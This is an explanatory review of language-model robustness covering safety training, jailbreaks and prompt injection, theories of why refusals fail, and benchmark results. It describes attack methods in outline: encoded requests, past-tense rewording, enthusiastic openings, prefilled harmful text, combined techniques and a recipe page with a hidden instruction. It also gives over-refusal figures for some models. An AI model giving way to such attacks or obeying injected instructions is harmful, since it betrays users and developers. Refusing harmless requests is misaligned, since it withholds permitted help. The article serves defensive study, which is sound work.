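# Robustness of language models to adversarial and unfamiliar prompts, and whether training on social interaction improves it

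## What robustness means for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do assistants that write code, read email or search the web. Developers train the models to follow accepted norms and refuse harmful requests. This training can fail when someone words a prompt (the text given to the model) to get round it, or when an innocent prompt is unlike anything in the training. Robustness is the extent to which a model still behaves as intended in both cases.

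One proposal for improving robustness is based on how people learn norms. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attributed the weakness of current models partly to training "in isolation" and proposed that models learn from simulated social interaction instead. To judge this proposal, readers need to know what ordinary training consists of, which failures are at issue and how researchers count them.

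### From raw text to a trained assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is inaccurate, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

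Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

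Supervised fine-tuning narrows that gap with demonstrations. People write the answer they would like to see, and the model learns to predict it. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from people's comparisons between answers. The model first produces several answers to the same prompt, and labellers rank them. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts the labellers' choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices as follows, where r(A) is the score of answer A:

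P(labeller prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

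Preference optimisation learns from the same kind of comparison but drops the separate reward model. The best-known method is Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They showed that one can rewrite the RLHF objective as a loss on the language model itself. For a prompt with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

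where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, σ is the logistic function (which turns any number into one between 0 and 1) and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. In words, each step makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, and pushes hardest where the model has the two in the wrong order.

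Two other methods are common in current work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow accepted norms. It uses general post-training methods. Developers can write demonstrations of good refusals, have labellers rank a refusal above a harmful answer, or do both. The choice may affect robustness. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the next token in text close to examples it has seen, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. He reports that RLHF generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning.

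### Adversarial prompts and unfamiliar ones

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has written or searched for in order to make a model depart from its intended behaviour. An out-of-distribution prompt is an input unlike those in the training under study. Because the first definition depends on the purpose behind a prompt and the second on its relation to the training data, a prompt can fit either, both or neither.

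Suppose a bookseller trains a chatbot never to give away the endings of detective novels, using only questions in English. One customer innocently asks in English who did it, much as in the training examples. This prompt is neither adversarial nor out of distribution. A second customer asks the same thing in Welsh, just as innocently, and the chatbot names the murderer. This prompt is out of distribution but not adversarial. A third customer, as a game, tries forty ordinary English phrasings until one works. These prompts are adversarial, though each resembles the training data. A fourth customer guesses that the bookseller forgot about Welsh and uses it for that reason. This prompt is both adversarial and out of distribution, even though its wording may be identical to the second customer's.

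The pretraining data for the chatbot in this example may have included plenty of Welsh, but its training about endings included none. The definition therefore has to specify which training it refers to.

Older research on machine learning used narrower definitions. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) defines an adversarial input as an ordinary input plus a change too small for a person to notice, and out-of-distribution robustness as a low average error across data sources the model has not seen. The first definition suits a classifier that sorts film reviews into good and bad, but it fits conversation badly because an attack on a chatbot may be a page of new text with no original to compare it with. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, therefore broadens the definition to include long contexts and other forms of attack.

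The second definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody outside the developer can be sure what a model was trained on. The 2023 study ruled out GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, as a test of unfamiliar inputs because ChatGPT's training data might have contained all of it.

Improving one kind of robustness may not improve the other. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to improve one kind on both, and found limited transfer between the two. Their tasks asked whether one sentence follows from another, which is quite different from refusing a harmful request, so the result may not apply there. Still, it is a reason to check which kind of robustness a training method improved. Some test suites, such as *aiXamine* (2026), give separate scores for perturbed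 inputs, jailbreaks and out-of-distribution inputs.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. The attacker is the user, and the model fails to carry out the developer's wishes.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, diverting it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a recipe page where the owner has hidden an instruction for AI models to praise a certain brand of frying pan. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can pass off one as the other. Praising a frying pan is not harmful in itself, so a model that refuses every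 harmful request could still follow the hidden instruction.

The meaning of "prompt injection" varies between papers. NIST calls the recipe-page case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user's own instructions override those of the application's designer. Below, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

Both problems remained in 2025. In March, NIST wrote that leading models still seemed vulnerable to many known forms of direct attack. In November, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded some progress in training models to resist attacks and found that the success rates of prompt injection had fallen over time.

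### Counting failures

The usual measure of robustness to attacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack draws a response judged harmful. If 30 of 200 requests draw such a response, the rate is 15%. With a sample of that size, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is roughly five percentage points on either side.

The attack success rate means little without a figure for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything scores 0% and is useless. Suppose the testers also send 200 harmless requests, some with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A model that refuses 8 of these has an over-refusal rate of 4%. If new training lowers the attack success rate from 15% to 5% but raises over-refusal from 4% to 40%, the model has mostly become more reluctant to answer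 rather than more robust. Lambert discusses over-refusal under over-optimisation, the harm that comes from training a model too hard on a reward that only approximates what people want.

A judge decides which responses count as harmful. The judge is either a person or, because there are many responses to check, another language model. Judges make mistakes, which researchers can measure against human opinion. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses, counting false alarms and misses separately. Mistakes can change a headline figure considerably. If a judge missed a third of the harmful responses in the example above, the reported figure would be 10% instead of 15%.

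Robustness results also depend on where the prompts come from. A static test gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, which makes models easy to compare, but once the list is public, developers may train on it, knowingly or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts for a chatbot. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it correctly classified 91% of the prompts from public collections and only 34% of those the researchers had newly written. The new set was small (145 prompts, against 1,300 public ones), but a gap of 57 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's explanation is that training had fitted the guardrail to the style of the public lists, or had perhaps included some of the same prompts. A guardrail is not a chat model, so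 the result may not apply to chat models.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence under test. The attacker may be a person who reads each refusal and tries again, or a second language model that does the same automatically, as in one of the jailbreak tests in *aiXamine*. Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined adversary would do, but their results are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. For example, a model with a 15% attack success rate after a hundred attempts is much more robust than one with the same rate after a single attempt.

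### Learning from social interaction

Social-interaction training means training a model on data or rewards that arise when several agents, simulated or human, respond to one another. It takes four main forms. In a simulated society, many agents run by language models answer questions, criticise and rate one another's answers, and revise their own, and the record becomes training data. In role-played scenes, a few characters face a particular situation, and the model learns from what they say and how the others react. Models can also learn from recorded human conversations, including some in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Finally, developers can train models together, as opponents or partners, so that each model's reward depends on what the others do. In self-play, one model takes both sides, which here are attacker and defender.

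Ordinary RLHF involves people, but it falls outside the definition of training on social interaction because labellers rank finished answers and no one replies to anyone. The distinction from distillation is less clear, since a weaker model that trains on a conversation among strong models is learning from both a social interaction and the strong models' outputs.

Liu and colleagues based their claim on a criticism of existing methods. Supervised fine-tuning, they argued, needs a great deal of human annotation, which is expensive and uneven in quality. RLHF replaces human judgement with a reward model, which may capture that judgement poorly, so a language model can earn high scores without behaving well. Other researchers had already reported that models trained this way could be jailbroken. Language models also don't learn norms as people do, by acting among others, receiving feedback and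 adjusting, and Liu and colleagues thought they often fall back on "safe answers", stock refusals that show no understanding of the situation.

Liu and colleagues say that training a language model in isolation leads to "subpar generalization in unfamiliar scenarios and vulnerability to adversarial attacks". Their method, Stable Alignment, instead trains the model on the record of a simulated society, including the agents' ratings, their written feedback and the successive revisions of each answer. They claim that a model trained this way does better than existing methods on tests of social norms, and that the feedback and revisions in particular make it much more robust to jailbreaks.

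## Theories of why safety training fails and what interaction could add

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of safety training to models' social isolation, but other researchers explain the same failures without mentioning society. They cite conflicts between a model's training goals, gaps in what safety training covers, and how little of a response safety training changes. If one of these explanations is right, social interaction can help only to the extent that it removes that cause.

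### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a model learns to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. For example, an attack may ask the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model complies because this request is harmless and training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal then becomes unlikely, because the model has learned from ordinary text that people who agree enthusiastically seldom decline in the next sentence.

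Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training never covered. The bookseller's chatbot could use Welsh because of its pretraining, but its training in discretion was only in English. Wei and colleagues' starkest example is a standard computer encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of harmful requests in an attack that used this encoding, against 3% when the same requests were in plain English. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable, mostly because it could not read the encoding, and answered only 3% of the encoded requests.

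Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to design attacks. They tried 30 methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The most effective combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and another worked on 84% of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. At least one attack succeeded for every request on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The researchers judged the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor.

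They also changed parts of the attacks to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the enthusiastic opening with a neutral greeting, the attack worked on two requests instead of seven against GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. An attack that forbade the usual language of refusal succeeded eight times, while a version with the rules reversed never succeeded. This is stronger evidence that the rules mattered.

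These results show that the two ideas predict where models are weak better than they explain what happens inside a model, especially since the strongest attacks exploited both weaknesses at once. Wei and colleagues acknowledged they could confirm their account only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published how they trained the models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for failure were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

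The two failure modes call for different remedies. Competing objectives are partly built into RLHF, which penalises the model for diverging from the original model and so trades safety against the habits of pretraining. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models or more data would remove the conflict, and suggested that developers might have to teach values from pretraining onwards. For mismatched generalisation, they argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

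Claude v1.3 shows how narrow a remedy can be. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed. Claude even refused a harmless request framed as role-play. But other attacks succeeded on all 32 requests. Training on social situations could be just as narrow, because agents in a simulated society might discuss thousands of moral dilemmas in English without ever encountering one in code.

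### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma, a similar model from Google, opened 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

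The researchers then forced the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, to begin their responses with a refusal phrase. The share of instructions that got harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model has already learned that text which begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can produce good test results by changing only the opening of a response.

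To see whether real training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, P(t) is its probability under the chat model and Q(t) its probability under the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Accordingly, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

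Both common kinds of training encourage this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the demonstrations, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then refuses. In RLHF, the model receives rewards for its own answers. Once it starts nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces the bad openings it could learn to recover from.

This also explains why attacks on the opening of an answer work so well, and it gives Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives a more exact mechanism. The measurements cover two families of small models, with GPT-4 as the judge, and newer models may differ. But Qi and colleagues also tested a remedy by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. The effect of safety training then reached further into the response, and the model often resisted the same attacks better. This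 result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the divergence alone. It also matters for the isolation argument, because the corrective examples involved no society or second agent.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Better training could in principle fix the weaknesses described so far. But in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no training that leaves some bad behaviour in a model can be safe.

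Their framework gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. It treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. After a prompt s, the weights change according to how well each part predicts s:

odds of the bad part = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

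The proof requires three things of the mixture. The weight α must be above zero. The bad part must have an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two parts must remain distinguishable: along text typical of the bad part, each new sentence must favour that part by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. Every such sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad part by a factor of roughly e^β or more. Since the factors compound, even a tiny α grows quickly. For any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

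(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

From experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) might be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough even though the bad part starts with a weight of only two in a billion. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

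Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as high for the RLHF model as for the base model. They conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The proof also extends to conversations. Each well-behaved reply becomes part of the text the model reads next, which raises the odds of the good part again, so the user needs more text to overcome the replies, roughly in proportion to their length. Conversation can therefore protect a model while people are using it, regardless of how it was trained.

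The theorem assumes that the bad part of the model stays bad and distinct however long the prompt becomes, so a non-zero chance of one bad sentence is not enough. It covers only the next sentence, so a model might misbehave for one sentence and then recover. An attacker also cannot look inside a commercial model and extract P₋. In the experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, sentences from a copy fine-tuned to behave badly worked as a substitute, but the behaviours tested were traits such as disagreeableness and political attitudes, not help with serious harm. The formula guarantees that a long enough prompt exists, but it gives only an upper bound on the length needed, so much shorter prompts may also work.

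The theorem also does not distinguish between training methods. It applies to a model trained on social interaction if that training leaves a bad part that meets the assumptions. Two methods can still differ greatly in α and β, and so in how much effort an attack takes. Whereas Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns what a prompt can undo, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit on what training can gain, namely the highest reward a model can earn for a given distance from its base version.

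### The isolation argument and its three ingredients

Liu and colleagues' comparison with how people learn norms is suggestive but loose. RLHF already rewards or penalises a model's own answers, so the isolation is not complete, and people who grew up among others still fall for confidence tricks. A bigger difficulty is that "isolation" covers several deficiencies. A model that learns from a simulated society may get new kinds of examples, see mistakes corrected and imitate stronger models, all in the same training run. If it becomes more robust, the improvement alone isn't enough to identify which of these was responsible.

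Researchers can test three parts of the proposal separately: more varied situations, feedback and revision, and an opponent that adapts. Each test should use the same base model, the same amount of training and an equally strong model to write the examples. Otherwise distillation could explain the result.

Training on more varied situations should reduce mismatched generalisation. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers could train two copies of a model by the same method and on the same number of examples, one on many kinds of situation and the other on few, and test both on kinds that neither has seen. This requires no interaction between agents. To test whether interaction adds anything, they could train one copy on a society's discussions of certain situations and another on a single model's answers to the same situations. If both did equally well, the society could help at most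 by supplying more varied situations. Liu and colleagues took their questions from an existing dataset, so the interaction in their experiment produced new answers to existing questions.

Feedback and revision could make safety training less shallow, because a revision shows how to turn a bad answer into a good one. Qi and colleagues' corrective examples do much the same within a single response. A suitable control would use the same first drafts and final answers as separate examples, without the comments or any link between a draft and its revision. A second control could attach each comment to the wrong answer, to test whether the content of the feedback matters. Having a model criticise its own drafts could show whether the feedback has to come from others.

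Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this component. When they left out the training stage that teaches revision, the model's score on their adversarial test fell from 8.23 to 6.59 out of 10. However, the model without that stage also had less training overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to revise.

An opponent that adapts could find weaknesses that no one thought to cover in the training data. Comparing training against such an opponent with training on a fixed list of attacks would not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the attacks themselves would also differ. A better control would record every prompt the opponent writes during training, then train a fresh copy of the defender on those prompts in the same order. Both defenders would see identical prompts, but only the original would face an opponent that responds to its weaknesses, so any difference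 between them would be due to adaptation.

Stable Alignment had no opponent that adapted to the model during training, since its agents commented on one another's answers before training began. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group, used such an opponent in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model learns by self-play to write attacks and to withstand them. Their control without an attacker appears to have trained only on plain requests. It would therefore have lacked both rewritten attacks and an adapting opponent, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

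### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect an adapting opponent to help. In their game, an attacker chooses a prompt, a defender answers and a judge scores the answer. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, with a refusal scoring 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it.

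V(A, D) is the average score when attacker A plays defender D. A pair of strategies A\* and D\* is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem is that a defender at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely.

The proof begins with a defender D₀ that refuses everything. It scores 0 against any attacker. Since no defender does better than D\* against A\*,

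V(A\*, D\*) ≥ V(A\*, D₀) = 0

Now suppose that D\* has a negative score, −c, on some prompt x. An attacker could send x every time and bring the average down to −c. Since no attacker does better than A\* against D\*,

V(A\*, D\*) ≤ −c < 0

The equilibrium value cannot be both negative and at least zero, so no such prompt exists.

If the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, that answer must be safe, because an unsafe answer would score −1 and the proof has ruled out negative scores. The paper's appendix assumes a fixed answer by treating the defender's reply to a prompt as a single response. But language models usually choose each token partly at random, as the models in Self-RedTeam did during training. The score on a prompt is then an average over many possible responses, and the proof guarantees only that this average is not negative.

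Suppose that 90% of a defender's responses to some prompt are safe and score +0.2, while the other 10% are harmful and score −1. The average is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.08

The prompt meets the condition, yet one response in ten is harmful. A user who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful response. More generally, if safe responses score s, the average is at least zero when the harmful share is at most s/(1 + s), so at s = 1, half the responses could be harmful.

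This can happen even at an exact equilibrium. For example, a game might have two prompts, one of which has no better answer than a refusal. The attacker always sends that prompt, and the defender always refuses it, for a score of 0. On the other prompt, the defender responds as in the example above. The attacker has no reason to switch to it, because +0.08 is worse for the attacker than 0. The defender gains nothing by improving its responses to that prompt, because the attacker never sends it. To guarantee that every response is safe, the defender must also be required to answer as well as possible on prompts that the attacker never sends. The harmful responses would then disappear, because a refusal always scores higher than −1.

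The guarantee also depends on the judge, because "safe" in the theorem means that the judge gives the response a score of zero or more. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm and gives responses containing it +0.2, the defender can produce that harm at equilibrium, and the attacker has no incentive to expose it.

The proof holds only if the attacker can send any prompt, and can send the same one every time. In training, the attacker was a language model that rewrote requests from a dataset, so it might never try a rare language or an unusual encoding. In the appendix, Liu, Jiang and colleagues further restrict the attackers to those that can still produce harmless prompts, and claim safety only against those attackers.

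They also require that the defender not refuse harmless requests, which excludes D₀, the defender on which the proof relies. A defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers all others safely could repair the argument, if such a defender exists. The reward used in training also differs from the theorem's. It gives a bonus for a harmless response, then a second bonus or a penalty depending on whether refusing was appropriate, so a refusal does not generally score zero. The argument still works for a defender with one fixed answer per prompt if the reward gives more weight to harmfulness than to refusal. Without these restrictions, a defender that refuses everything would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem by itself does not rule out over-refusal.

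Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that they do not prove it will. Self-RedTeam stopped after 200 training steps, and its models still gave harmful answers to some attacks in later tests. If their theorem and Wolf and colleagues' theorem use the same scores, a defender whose average score is never negative cannot contain the kind of bad part that Wolf and colleagues assume, since a long enough prompt would push its average below zero. Liu, Jiang and colleagues' theorem therefore describes a model from which training has removed the bad part, while Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes a model that still has some of it.

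## Automated tests of finished models under attack and on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers test released models by sending them hundreds or thousands of prompts. This requires no access to the models' weights or training data, so it works on commercial models as well as open ones.

### Families of attack

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 kinds of attack on 33 models, drawing on a collection of 510 harmful behaviours. A version of Llama 2 trained for the purpose judged most of the responses. Every model did badly against at least one attack, though each attack had a low success rate on at least one model.

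One family of attacks uses an algorithm to search for a string of text, often gibberish, that makes a harmful answer more likely. These strings can work less well on newer models. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that strings optimised on Vicuna, an open model, drew harmful answers to 47% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% from the later GPT-4o. Developers can also train a model to resist this kind of search. When Mazeika and colleagues did this with a small open model, the search succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust ordinarily trained models in the study. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently.

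In another family, a second language model words the request, reads the target's response and tries again. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an adaptive attack of this kind on three Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco also tried persuasion, in which the attacker model has one attempt to give the request a respectable purpose or a fictional frame, and fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. Five models from different companies judged each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the response was harmful. The attack success rates were:

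| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting, where the model responded | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, where the model responded | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Repeated rewriting worked best on all three models. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, which suggests that skilful wording mattered at least as much as learning from refusals. The models differed more under persuasion, which almost always failed against Fable 5 but worked on the newer Fable 5.1 nearly as often as repeated rewriting did.

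Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 also returned no response to 44% of the rewriting and persuasion attempts. When it did respond, repeated rewriting succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Returning no response is a sound defence against a harmful request, but every request in the study was harmful, so the results cannot show whether Fable 5 fails to respond to harmless requests just as often.

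Persuading a model takes less work than repeatedly rewriting the prompt. In tests based on US crimes, *LJ-Bench* (2026) found the two methods nearly equally effective on Google's Gemini models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main judge.

Attackers can also combine known techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested 1,500 fixed combinations for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The 360 requests covered five kinds of threat: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields. Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks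 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 was one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The automatic judge in that study, which used GPT-5.4 mini, often failed to recognise harmful responses. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. At that miss rate, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. Finding no universal combination also does not mean that a model is safe. Franco's repeated rewriting drew harmful responses from Fable 5 on 393 requests. The two results are compatible because Timm and colleagues were looking for a single attack that works on most requests, whereas Franco counted the requests on which some rewording worked.

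Long conversations let an attacker build up to a request gradually, but there is little evidence here on how much that helps. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, scored by three judges. Four of the 15 ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, before any gradual build-up was possible. Claude had the highest jailbreak rate, at two in five, but with so few conversations the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 85%. Gemini's test was also easier, because the attacker model refused to write three of the attacks on it.

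Resistance to one kind of jailbreak does not reliably predict resistance to another. In *aiXamine*, which covers 121 models, the gap between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories averaged 47 points out of 100. Models with better jailbreak scores also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, although the correlation was moderate (−0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests).

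Finally, an attacker can keep trying. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded 100 harmful requests in the past tense, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% on the first attempt and to 88% within 20 attempts. If every request had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 20, so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others.

### Refusals in a new tense, format or setting

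It is surprising that changing the tense works, because the rewordings, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, did not hide the subject of the requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 1% of the same requests in their original form. The 88% rate was measured with GPT-4 as judge. It was 73% with a simple rule-based judge and 65% with Llama 3 70B, so the effect is large with all three. With GPT-4 judging, the rate within 20 attempts was 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B. The future tense was less effective, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude.

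Models may answer a question about how people did something in the past more vaguely than a request for instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this with OpenAI's o1 models, which often gave generic information that would be less useful to an attacker. Some of the successful attacks may therefore be less serious than they appear from the percentages.

As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples and ordinary conversations the rest, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 3% to 6%. With 5% refusals, no attack succeeded, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests. Training on past-tense examples thus led the model to refuse past-tense requests it had not seen in training.

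Refusals may carry over better between languages than between tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier research in which the effects of preference training tended to generalise to other languages, so a real chatbot might have been more likely to refuse the Welsh-speaking customer in the bookseller example.

Unusual formats seem to be less of a weakness than they once were. Wei and colleagues' computer encoding worked on GPT-4 34% of the time, whereas Franco's fixed disguises, which included encodings, worked at most 0.17% of the time in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Franco's judges were stricter and the models came from a different company, but stricter judging alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Ordinary-looking context can be more of a problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often when the request referred to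 an accompanying text, such as a profile of a person, though these requests also differed in content from the others.

Letting a model act as well as talk is a bigger change of setting. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as programs that look up patient records or transfer money. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to agents. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, presenting the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply. Claude Opus 5 judged whether a text was a refusal, and 20 fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe.

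The five open models in the study refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests that a model had refused, the share that led to an unsafe tool call under normal prompting was:

| Model | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 10% |

Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The agent prompts also named particular tools, while the chat prompts did not, so wording could account for some of the gap between the two settings.

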